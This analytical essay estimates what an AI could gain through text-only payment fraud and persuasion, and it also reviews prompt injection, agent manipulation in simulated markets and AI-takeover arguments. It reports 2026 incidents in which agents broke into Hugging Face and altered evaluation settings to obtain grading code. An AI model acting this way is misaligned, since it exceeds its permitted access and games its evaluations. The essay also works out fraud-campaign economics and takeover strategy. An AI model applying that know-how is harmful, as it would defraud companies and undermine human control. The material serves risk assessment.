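| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | About $6,300 a month |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | About $8,900 a month |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | About $20,700 a month |

The median loss from fraud by owners and executives is nine and a half times that from fraud by ordinary employees. Their frauds last almost three times as long and take a little over three times as much per month, so duration and monthly amount contribute about equally to the difference. The monthly comparison is rough because it relies on dividing one median by another. If each group's chance of discovery were constant from month to month, these durations would imply a monthly chance of about 8 percent for employees, 5 percent for managers and 3 percent for owners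 and executives.

The true chances are probably lower, because ACFE's cases include only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated.

Part of this pattern should carry over to AI, because an AI with an executive's permissions could also approve larger sums with fewer signatures. ACFE attributes more than half of its cases to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. An AI whose role lets it change its own limits, or the records people use to check it, could do comparable harm whatever its title.

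Rank also has social advantages. Staff may hesitate to question an executive who can dismiss them, but they can question a purchasing program without that risk. Offenders who had worked for their employer for more than ten years caused a median loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year. Some of that difference presumably comes from trust and knowledge of the company. An AI could acquire the knowledge in days by reading the company's files, but colleagues may take longer to trust it.

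Companies would also discover misuse by an AI differently. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Of the offenders, 39 percent were living beyond their means and 29 percent had financial difficulties, which colleagues can notice. An AI wouldn't show these signs, but it usually leaves a complete record of its actions, which a human thief rarely does, and software can review that record every day. If the company does review it, misuse by an AI might last days rather than the eight months an employee's fraud lasts, although an AI can spend a month's budget in minutes.

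ACFE's definition of occupational fraud requires personal enrichment through deliberate misuse of the employer's resources. Most of what goes wrong with deployed AI is not deliberate in this sense, so the rate at which employees steal doesn't show how often an AI would. The size of the losses is a more useful guide to what an AI could take at a given level of authority if it tried. By that standard, most of the budgets in the AI-run businesses are small. Mona's entire $21,000 budget is less than half of what the median dishonest employee takes, and even Andon Market's $100,000 is below the median for a manager. An agent with administrative control of a company's cloud account could take much more.

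### Agents that exceeded their access in 2026

In the most serious published incident of 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

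On July 19, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened security and monitoring.

These findings describe intrusion and cooperation among agents. None involves an agent persuading an employee to grant it access, so they add little to an estimate of what an AI could get from people by asking. The over-broad cloud role at Anthropic is more relevant, but an automated check stopped it, and the cause appears to have been a mistake.

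The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that persuasion of this kind is rare. A break-in leaves traces that security teams look for. But when a manager agrees to a well-argued request, the only trace may be an approval that looks like any other, so the company might never have reason to investigate. An AI that can get something by asking also has less need to break in for it. The agents in the Hugging Face case did write a great many messages, but they sent them to one another.

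## When the message is read by another AI system

Companies have begun to use AI agents to sort mail, match invoices, negotiate prices and buy supplies, so a request for money may reach an agent before a person. An agent doesn't get tired or worry about its job, but a sender can test messages privately on the same model, and a message that deceives one copy may deceive thousands. An agent may also mistake part of a message for an instruction from its owner.

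### Persuading an agent or hijacking it

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as placing instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page, to make an AI model do something its user did not ask for. The Record gives the example of a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the applicant. Screening software might follow the instruction instead of reading it as part of the CV.

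This can happen because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the outside content as one sequence of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the technology has no built-in way to tell the two apart. The NCSC compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone can misuse to do things they lack the privileges to do themselves. A payables agent would be one if an outsider could get it to release money by sending an email.

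Whether a message to an AI agent counts as persuasion or software exploitation depends on how it works. A false email that convinces a payables agent that a supplier has changed banks is persuasion. The agent makes the decision the company gave it to make, but on false information, and a clerk could make the same mistake. Hidden text that makes the agent skip the decision and pay exploits a software flaw. A forged note from a finance director that tells the agent to waive a check falls somewhere in between, but closer to persuasion because it could deceive a person in the same way.

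This middle group is probably growing, since OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One attack it describes imitated messages about a corporate restructuring and succeeded half the time, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Prompt Injection Defenses Use Social Engineering Framework* (2026). OpenAI also expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. It is wrong in one respect, because a clerk who believes a false invoice still knows that the invoice isn't an order from the employer.

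### Practising on a copy

Each message a sender tests on a real employee could raise an alarm. If the reader is an AI model that the sender can also use, the sender can avoid much of that risk by testing drafts in private. Suppose one draft in 100 would get an agent to accept a false request, and each draft's chance is independent. A sender who tries 300 drafts then has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that works. At three cents a draft, the cost of an email in the Braunschweig trial, 300 drafts would cost $9. The sender then needs to send only the successful draft, so Lohn and Jackson's penalty for sending many messages hardly applies.

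Identical agents also fail on the same requests. If 1,000 clerks each have a 1 percent chance of accepting a request, about ten will accept it. If 1,000 companies run the same agent with the same instructions, nearly all of them may accept it, or nearly all may refuse.

Companies give their agents different instructions, records and tools, so a message that works on a private copy may not work elsewhere. Defenders can also practise. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI trains language models to attack its browser agent, then retrains the agent to resist the attacks they discover. Such a fix can reach every copy at once, whereas a company has to train its clerks one by one.

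### How an email agent's instructions affect what it lets through

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested how much an agent's standing instructions affect its judgment of phishing. The test used 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails that an AI model wrote around real malicious links. Eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged every email under ten sets of instructions. In each of the 220,000 decisions, the agent had to either proceed with the link or block it.

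Six of the ten sets represented ordinary ways to configure an assistant. The averages across all 11 models were:

| Emphasis of the instructions | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% |
| Productivity and safety | 30% | 30% |
| Trust among colleagues | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| None, only the task | 43% | 23% |
| Speed | 55% | 26% |

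GPT-4o-mini changed the most, letting through less than 1 percent of phishing under the security instructions and 97 percent under the instructions that emphasized speed. The speed instructions described a busy boss and discouraged "excessive verification". A company might easily write instructions like these without thinking about fraud.

Litvak then instructed the models to compare the sender's internet domain with the link's. The best four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions caught 93 to 97 percent of phishing and blocked 2 to 5 percent of legitimate email. Two of the four used GPT-4o-mini, the model with the 97 percent failure rate.

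Even these error rates could be a nuisance in a real inbox, where phishing is much rarer than in the test. Suppose one email in 100 is phishing. The best setup for GPT-5.2 caught 93.4 percent of phishing and blocked 2 percent of legitimate email. Out of 10,000 emails, it would catch about 93 of the 100 phishing messages and block 198 legitimate ones. About two out of three blocked emails would therefore be legitimate.

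Senders could also exploit the domain rule easily by using the same domain for the phishing email and its link. This cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate under the rule from 99 to 30 percent. Nearly all of the longer explanations that models gave for letting such emails through cited the matching domains as a sign of legitimacy. In a separate test, the rule also led GPT-4o-mini to block 72 percent of genuine emails with links to other companies' sites.

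Litvak concludes that an agent probably needs outside facts, such as the age of a domain. Checking domain age might have caught the August invoice campaign, which used newly registered domains. The domain-matching rule would not help against a payment request that contains no link.

### Are agents easier to deceive than people?

Litvak compares the agents' failure rates with human rates of roughly 9 to 20 percent, taken from Verizon's 2024 report and a 2025 study by Braun and colleagues. Litvak writes in the paper's background section that agents can fail at rates "exceeding 97%", but the highest rate in the detailed results is 97 percent.

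This comparison is too loose to show that agents are five or ten times as susceptible as people. The people and the agents received different emails, and Litvak deliberately chose links that were hard to recognize as malicious. The 97 percent figure is also the worst result from many combinations, while the human figures come from ordinary phishing exercises. Click rates in the human trials described earlier ranged from 1.4 to 54 percent, so the ratio depends heavily on which human study is used.

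Many people also never open a test email, whereas the agent had to judge every one. In the American university trial, only about half of recipients opened the message. If the same was true in the studies behind the 9 to 20 percent, the rate among people who opened the email would be about 18 to 40 percent. That range overlaps with the agents' average under several of the ordinary instructions. The human figures also don't count genuine emails that people wrongly ignored, so they can't show whether people balance the two kinds of error better than the agents do.

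The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a careless configuration can make an agent much worse than a typical employee. But Litvak tested fast, cheap models and left out the more expensive reasoning models. The tested models are also at least several months old now, so current agents may do better.

AI email assistants can also speed up business email compromise, according to research by the security company Barracuda reported in *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). An assistant that searches a mailbox and drafts replies would presumably save time for someone who had taken over the mailbox, though the takeover itself would involve more than persuasion.

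### Agents that buy, sell and negotiate

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or prompt injection. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

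Replying first gave a business a larger advantage than anything else the researchers measured. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. An AI seller that answers within a second could therefore win orders even from an agent that resists its false claims. A company could remove this advantage by making its agent collect several offers before choosing.

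Skill at bargaining changed prices by much less. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer did when facing a strong seller, and weaker sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less than a strong seller did when facing a strong buyer. The average price was about $1.4 million because the goods included real estate, so 2 percent was nearly $30,000.

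In the market Anthropic ran for 69 employees, agents made 186 real deals worth just over $4,000. Across that market and three parallel versions, the stronger Claude model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Nobody was trying to defraud anyone, so these figures measure what an AI might gain from better negotiation rather than from deception.

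Some of the buying agents that Zhu and colleagues tested also agreed to exceed the budgets in their instructions, in 0.4 to 12 percent of cases depending on the model. Others revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. A limit set on the agent's payment card would prevent it from going over budget, but the agent could still overpay within that limit.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sellers gain by cheating. The researchers simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each and told 20 of them to exploit the others. The share of these sellers' agreed deals that went through with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent, and reached 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33 in simulated money, mostly from selling items the agents never had.

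Most of the buying agents inspected the item before confirming the deal, but the simulated inspection only repeated the quality stated in the seller's listing, so these results don't necessarily mean that the agents were careless. When Wang and colleagues assumed that an inspection would reveal the real item and that the buyer would refuse a bad one, the gain from dishonesty almost vanished, with ordinary sellers earning $17.65 a week and dishonest ones $18.18. A receiving report in a three-way match protects a company in the same way, because the seller doesn't write it.

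A shared record also limited deception in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), where generic lies had little effect because honest agents trusted a public ledger over unverified claims. The most effective attack combined more specific lies with trade proposals designed to waste honest agents' resources, and it reduced those agents' market gains by 13.3 percent.

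### A shopkeeper and its supervisor

In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal tested an AI agent with real money by letting Claudius, the AI shopkeeper from Anthropic's office, run a vending business in its newsroom. Joanna Stern's account of the test appears in To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists could message the agent. One sent more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a giveaway, and another cited a fake company rule to get it to stop charging. Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 and gave away almost all its stock. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

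Anthropic then added a newer model and a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to supervise the first. This worked until a reporter produced forged board papers suspending the supervisor's authority. Both agents accepted them, and everything became free again. The journalists had permission to cause trouble and could keep trying for days, so their success is weak evidence of how often a single message would work. But the forgery didn't exploit a software flaw, and an AI could write such papers as easily as a reporter.

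The supervisor was also lenient in Anthropic's own shops. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to give customers easier financial terms, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Two such agents may formally satisfy segregation of duties while providing little more protection than one. A second agent built on a different model would probably add more protection.

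### Payment rules that don't depend on judgment

Software applies a fixed rule more consistently than people do. Anthropic's human testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while ordinary matching software checks the thousandth invoice the same way as the first and treats a request from the chief executive like any other. A language model also resists fatigue, but the forged board papers suggest that it can still defer to apparent authority.

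Companies can let an AI agent read messages and propose payments while ordinary software enforces the limits. If that software pays only into accounts already on file, a sender who wants money paid into a new account has to persuade whoever can change the file. Anthropic found that fixed procedures also helped Claudius, which set more realistic prices once it had to research costs and delivery times before quoting. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person still had to check its purchases.

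How much all this improves a sender's chances depends on how many companies let an AI approve payments by itself. In the PYMNTS survey, 43 percent of companies used AI to detect payment fraud, but that is only indirect evidence, because flagging a suspicious payment is a much smaller responsibility than releasing one.

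## Estimating the total, its scale and its limits

An outside AI that sent one false payment request to each of 100,000 companies might keep about $1.2 million. This estimate multiplies six numbers, some of which nobody has measured, so the true amount could plausibly be 30 times lower or 13 times higher. Reported fraud losses narrow the range somewhat, because the estimate has to be consistent with what criminals already get.

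### A campaign against 100,000 companies

Suppose an AI poses as a supplier or an executive and asks one employee at each company for a payment. It uses only text, doesn't break into any systems, and collects the money through the bank accounts of people it has recruited by message. In the table, "measured" means that someone observed the value, though sometimes for an easier request than a payment. "Inferred" values are extrapolated from a measurement, and "assumed" values are judgments.

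| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 100,000 (assumed) | 100,000 (assumed) | 100,000 (assumed) |
| Share delivered and read | 10% (assumed) | 25% (inferred) | 50% (measured) |
| Compliance rate | 0.1% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 10% (measured) |
| Chance of passing the checks | 2% (assumed) | 10% (inferred) | 20% (measured) |
| Amount per successful request | $50,000 (inferred) | $123,000 (measured) | $185,000 (measured) |
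| Share retained | 10% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 70% (inferred) |

About half of the staff in the American university trial opened the test email. The central value for delivery assumes that filters also stop half of the messages. About 10 percent of those who opened the trial's emails entered data, but the emails came from internal addresses and nobody had to pay anything. The central compliance rate is a guess that a payment request from outside would succeed one-tenth as often.

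The 20 percent chance of passing the checks is the success rate that treasury staff reported for false payment requests. Some of those requests involved phone calls or hijacked mailboxes, so the central value is 10 percent.

The central amount is the FBI's mean loss for business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. The high amount comes from the insurer Coalition's 2024 claims, where BEC that led to a fraudulent transfer caused an average initial loss of $185,000, according to Insurance Journal. The low amount is roughly what the August 2026 invoice campaign requested. The FBI and Coalition averages cover only money that victims sent, so they already reflect the extra checks that large payments face.

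The share retained accounts for frozen payments and money lost to mule-account holders. If the AI couldn't recruit anyone to receive the payments, both this share and the total would be zero.

| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests read | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Employees who comply | 10 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Payments made | 0.2 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Money leaving the companies | $10,000 | $3.1 million | $185 million |
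| Money the AI keeps | $1,000 | $1.2 million | $130 million |

In the low case, there would be one successful payment for every five such campaigns. This would lose money, since the emails alone would cost about $3,000.

All five uncertain factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. Changing one at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Factor changed | Money kept at its low value | Money kept at its high value |
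|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | $123,000 | $12.3 million |
| Chance of passing the checks | $246,000 | $2.5 million |
| Share retained | $308,000 | $2.2 million |
| Share delivered and read | $492,000 | $2.5 million |
| Amount per successful request | $500,000 | $1.9 million |

The compliance rate adds more uncertainty to the estimate than any other factor, because its high value is 100 times its low one, while no other factor varies more than tenfold. A trial measuring how often payables staff start a payment after reading a false request would improve the estimate more than any other single study.

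If the errors in the five factors are unrelated, they partly cancel. A common approximation takes the logarithm of each factor's distance from its central value, squares these, adds them up and takes the square root:

**log(combined ratio) = √(sum of the squared logs of the separate ratios)**

This gives a range of about $40,000 to $17 million. The upper end may be too low if the factors are correlated.

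### One request, one company, one year

In the central case, a request brings in about $12 on average, but only one in 4,000 brings in any money, and that one leaves the sender with about $49,000. The result of a small campaign therefore depends heavily on luck. An AI that sent only 4,000 requests would have a 37 percent chance of getting no payment.

**One company** would yield little more from several requests than from one, because repeated attempts raise alarms and reach people with the same training, protected by the same filter. Five requests would bring in about $60 on average if each had an independent chance, and perhaps not much more than $12 if the company reacted the same way to all of them. If every factor were at its high value, a single request would bring in about $1,300 on average. The largest known cases show that a company that keeps paying for months can lose tens of millions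 of dollars, but such companies are rare and a sender can't count on finding one.

**One year** of effort might consist of twelve campaigns of the same size. Later campaigns would probably bring in less, because companies and banks learn from earlier attempts. If each campaign brought in 20 percent less than the one before, which is an assumption, the AI would keep about $5.7 million in total. Applying the same uncertainty as before gives a range of roughly $200,000 to $77 million. If each campaign brought in half as much as the one before, the total would be $2.5 million, almost all of it from the first few months. If all twelve did equally well, the total would be about $14.8 million.

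These amounts are for an impostor. Nobody seems to have measured how an AI that openly asked strangers for money would do.

### Comparing the estimate with reported losses

Microsoft's detection figures suggest about 48 million BEC attempts a year. If one in 4,000 succeeded, as in the central case, they would result in about 12,000 payments. The FBI received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, about twice that estimate.

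Many of those complaints involved break-ins, phone calls or home buyers, so an estimate for text alone should be lower than the total. Coalition's claims suggest that outsiders using only messages could account for at most 19 to 39 percent of transfer frauds. Applying that share to the complaints gives at most 4,700 to 9,700 cases. The central estimate may therefore be about 1.2 to 2.5 times too high for an ordinary criminal.

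The agreement is closer than the data justify, because Microsoft's and the FBI's figures cover different groups of victims. The comparison also tests only the number of payments, because the amount per payment came from the same FBI report.

The estimate is more useful for ruling out the extremes. At the high values, one attempt in 100 would succeed, so 48 million attempts would produce 480,000 payments worth $89 billion, about 29 times the reported losses. At the low values, there would be about 100 payments a year. Neither extreme fits the present average, but a sender much better than today's criminals could still do far better than average for a while, especially before companies had seen its methods.

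### Why losses barely rose as AI writing spread

Reported BEC losses rose only 3 percent from 2023 to 2025, before adjustment for inflation, while tools that write fluent business email became available to almost everyone. This may be because message quality was never the main obstacle. Alternatively, criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, or the effect may not yet appear in the statistics.

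Other kinds of fraud grew much faster over the same two years, according to the FBI:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| Romance | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% |
| BEC | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |

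The frauds that grew fastest mostly target individuals, who have no approval limits or second signatures. Victims report all five frauds to the same website, so a general delay in reporting can't easily explain why BEC alone stayed flat. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that companies' payment checks held up, because criminals may simply have moved to easier victims. Cryptocurrency investment fraud also accounts for $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses, and a bank can't recall cryptocurrency as it can a transfer.

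Insurance data show the same trend. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* reports that Coalition's BEC claims became 15 percent more frequent in 2025, while the average loss fell 28 percent to $27,000. The FBI's figures also show about 15 percent more BEC complaints and a lower mean loss. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that the average cost across all types of claims fell 19 percent as attacks increased. The insurer credits better security and faster responses, which is plausible, but it has an incentive to say so because it also sells security services.

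How criminals use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. According to Columbia Engineering, a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, without changing their strategies. These corrections help a criminal only if the errors would have exposed the request as fraudulent.

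The case for slow adoption rests partly on the same study, which conservatively estimated that AI had written at least 14 percent of the BEC emails it examined as of April 2025. The security company VIPRE put the share at 40 percent, according to BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated*. The two companies see different customers' mail and may use different detection methods, so the true share is uncertain. It affects how much the trend can reveal. Suppose that a share *s* of messages comes from AI, that each of these is *k* times as likely to succeed as a human-written one, and that nothing else changes. Then:

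**growth in successful frauds = s × (k − 1)**

BEC complaints to the FBI rose by 15 percent from 2023 to 2025. If AI caused all of that rise and wrote 14 percent of the messages, each AI-written message was about 2.1 times as successful as a human-written one. If it wrote 40 percent, each was about 1.4 times as successful. A modest rise in complaints is therefore compatible with AI doubling a criminal's success rate, provided that AI wrote a small share of the messages. The true effect could be larger if defences improved over the period, or smaller if criminals sent more messages.

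Both explanations are probably partly right. The contrast with other frauds suggests that checks limited losses through 2025, but criminals had not yet made full use of AI, since fixing typos is a small part of what a current model can do. The figures stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show the effect of the much stronger models released in 2026.

### What happens as the volume grows

Czybik and colleagues spent three cents per email. At that price, 100,000 requests cost about a quarter of one percent of what the central campaign keeps, so making them free would barely change the profit. Speed matters more, because a person who spent seven minutes on each email would need almost six years of full-time work to write 100,000.

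A successful campaign makes later requests less likely to work. When an employee reports a false request, the company can warn its staff, its email provider can block similar messages and its bank can flag the receiving account. Varying the wording makes messages harder to block, but a warning about unexpected changes to bank details applies however a message is worded. Other senders also make employees more suspicious, so if ten AIs run the same kind of campaign, companies receive ten times as many false requests and each AI has a harder time persuading staff.

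Checks also become more useful as attempts increase. A small company may find callbacks a nuisance if it has never seen a false invoice, but it has good reason to insist on them if one arrives every week. If tighter checks cut the chance of passing from 10 percent to 1 percent, the central campaign would keep $123,000, a tenth as much. The AI would have to raise the compliance rate from 1 percent to 10 percent to make up for that through better writing alone.

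Receiving accounts set a harder limit. The number of payments an AI can collect is the smaller of the number it persuades companies to make and the number its accounts can take:

**payments collected = min(successful requests, accounts × payments per account)**

Suppose an AI has recruited 50 account holders and banks close each account after one payment. It can collect at most 50 payments, or about $2.5 million after losses, whether it sends 200,000 requests or 20 million. It could recruit more people by text, but every recruit adds to the risk of exposure. Reusing an account is also risky. In Portland's case, an earlier victim's complaint helped stop the $6.7 million payment.

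Law enforcement mostly reaches an AI through its account holders, who would fear arrest even if the AI did not, and through their banks. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $261 million that organizations in critical sectors such as energy and health care had lost, and succeeded with 56 percent of it. The share frozen ranged from 31 to 100 percent across sectors, so the share a sender kept could vary widely even if its messages worked equally well in all of them.

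An AI could try to collect payments before most companies adapt by sending all its requests at once. The August campaign sent more than a million emails in three days, and 1.2 million requests at the central success rate would produce 300 payments. But the AI would need about 300 accounts ready on the same day, and email providers would recognize such a burst more easily than messages scattered over a year. Sending the requests more slowly would reduce both problems but give companies time to tighten their checks.

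Scaling up by a factor of 100 would therefore bring in less than 100 times as much. A full hundredfold increase would mean about 30,000 successful payments a year, more than all the BEC complaints the FBI now receives. Banks, insurers and governments would almost certainly respond long before payments reached that number.

### How much computing power the money would buy

An AI might want money mainly to rent computing power. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median reserved price of $3.26 an hour in November 2026 for the H100, an older but still widely used Nvidia chip. Renting one for a full year (8,760 hours) would cost about $28,600. The central campaign would pay for about 43 H100s for a year, and the central year of effort would pay for about 200.

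Newer chips cost more. Sarı's on-demand median for the B200 was $7.99 an hour, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 at the end of November. At these prices, $5.7 million would rent between 69 and 82 B200s for a year.

That is enough to run many copies of a capable model, but small compared with what a large company uses. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost $28.6 million, five times the central year's total. Even an AI that collected all the BEC losses reported to the FBI in 2025 could rent only about 107,000 H100s for a year.

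An AI already deployed inside a company might get as much more easily. If the agents of 95 OpenAI researchers each diverted $60,000 a year, a tenth of the median researcher's AI use, they would obtain the same $5.7 million directly as computing power, without having to arrange a bank account. This assumes that nobody would notice for a year, which may be less likely with 95 researchers than with one.

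### The case that persuasion could lead to large-scale power

A few million dollars is far from control over a government or an industry, but some people argue that an AI could gain that control mainly by persuasion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes social manipulation among six abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage. An AI that excelled at it could recruit people to work for it, convince the people confining it to let it out, and persuade states and organizations to do what it wanted. Bostrom has in mind a system far better at this than any person, which would be a much larger advantage than the 4.6-point lead over elite debaters.

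The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that even a human could persuade a gatekeeper. In his AI-box experiments, which began in 2002, he played an AI confined to a text chat, and a volunteer played the person deciding whether to release it. The volunteers had said that no argument would move them. By his account, he won the first two games, then one of three games with higher stakes. He did not publish the conversations.

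Five games are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and it could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The volunteers also knew that nothing would really escape. Still, the results are evidence that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is a poor guide to whether they can. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because each gatekeeper decided alone. If Yudkowsky's true success rate were the 60 percent seen in these games, and he had to persuade three gatekeepers independently, he would succeed about 22 percent of the time.

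Some writers on AI safety forums have recently argued that an AI wouldn't need to persuade most people, or even be much more persuasive than a talented politician. It could support many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who gained influence. Some leaders have taken over countries partly through persuasion, often during a crisis, and an AI could wait for a crisis. Others suggest that a merely likeable AI could be dangerous if it brought together capable people who would not otherwise have trusted each other. The most valuable target might be the head of an AI company, because the company's products write other companies' software and talk to a vast number of people.

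The money from text-only fraud could help with a plan to take power. At $100,000 each, $5.7 million would pay 57 people for a year. They could make phone calls, open accounts and attend meetings, which would remove several of the limits on an AI working only by text. But paying people is only a small part of taking power, and many organizations with much larger budgets have little power.

Supporting many people at once also has a weakness. If each of 100 allies has a 1 percent chance of gaining great influence, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. But if the AI tries them one after another, and each also has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan and ending it, the chance of success before exposure is at most about 17 percent, however many allies the AI recruits. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows that the chance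 of success depends heavily on whether discovering one ally leads to the others.

### The case that people and institutions adapt

A common reply on the same forums is that people start to resist a strange new influence when they notice it, whereas a flaw in a computer program remains until somebody fixes it, and that rivals for power have strong reasons to expose each other. Some also argue that evolution has long selected humans for persuasion but not for mathematics, so an AI may have less room to surpass them at persuasion. The experiments with champion debaters weaken the argument from evolution, at least for conversations of about fifteen minutes, but not the argument about resistance, because nobody in those experiments had a chance to warn anyone else.

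In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two meanings of power that people often confuse in the debate. "Power-to" is the ability to do things, and money and computing power increase it. "Power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it, as when a researcher grows rich by curing a disease. An AI that acquired $5.7 million, or even $5.7 billion, would therefore not automatically have power over humanity, and anyone claiming that it would gain such power would still need to explain how.

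Bales also argues that the case for AI seeking power over people depends on a fairly narrow range of abilities. A weak AI can't get such power, and a very strong one may have little use for human labour and little to fear from human opposition. Only an AI between these extremes would both need people and be able to control them. Much of the case for persuasion depends on this middle range, because an AI that can do everything itself doesn't need allies. However, people might still be able to stop such an AI or grant it something it lacks.

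Within that range, cooperation may serve an AI better than force. People under attack may retaliate, try to shut the AI down, and use other AI systems to help them. Trade avoids those risks. But Bales acknowledges that an AI could also gain power over people without force, through economic pressure and social manipulation. This matters here because people retaliate only against what they notice, and someone an AI has persuaded may defend it.

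Research on political campaigns gives another reason for doubt. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), argues more broadly that people are good at rejecting messages that conflict with their beliefs or interests, and that propaganda mostly works on those who already agree. The petition experiments fit this view, since the extra signatures came mainly from supporters.

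But these findings mostly concern brief contact or messages that are the same for everyone. They show less about an AI that talks to one person every day for a year. Current models have moved opinions on single policies by 10 points or more in one conversation. Limits on mass persuasion also offer little protection if an AI needs to persuade only a few people in the right positions.

### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

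Those who think modest superiority at persuasion is enough need evidence that influence lasts and grows. In experiments so far, the effect of a single conversation mostly faded within months, and it is unknown whether repeated conversations would prevent this. They also need evidence that people would keep helping an AI when doing so involved a serious sacrifice or risk, such as losing a job or breaking the law, and people's willingness to give away part of a £1 bonus is very weak evidence of that.

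Those who expect institutions to adapt need to show that they will adapt in time. Companies can learn from frequent fraud because they eventually discover missing payments, and the next attempt is usually no worse than the last. An attempt to gain control of an AI company or a government might happen only once, and might go unrecognized until it had succeeded. The flat BEC losses are therefore better evidence about ordinary payments than about rare decisions with irreversible results.

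Both sides also need to know whether the people with the most authority face real checks. A chief executive may be able to override the rules that bind a payables clerk, and the staff who would have to object work for that executive. A modest experiment could test this by having an AI spend several weeks trying to persuade a group with a leader, in which some members can object and others can investigate. If the group resisted even when its leader was convinced, that would support the case for adaptation. If the others usually followed the leader, requiring a second signature would offer much less protection than it appears to.
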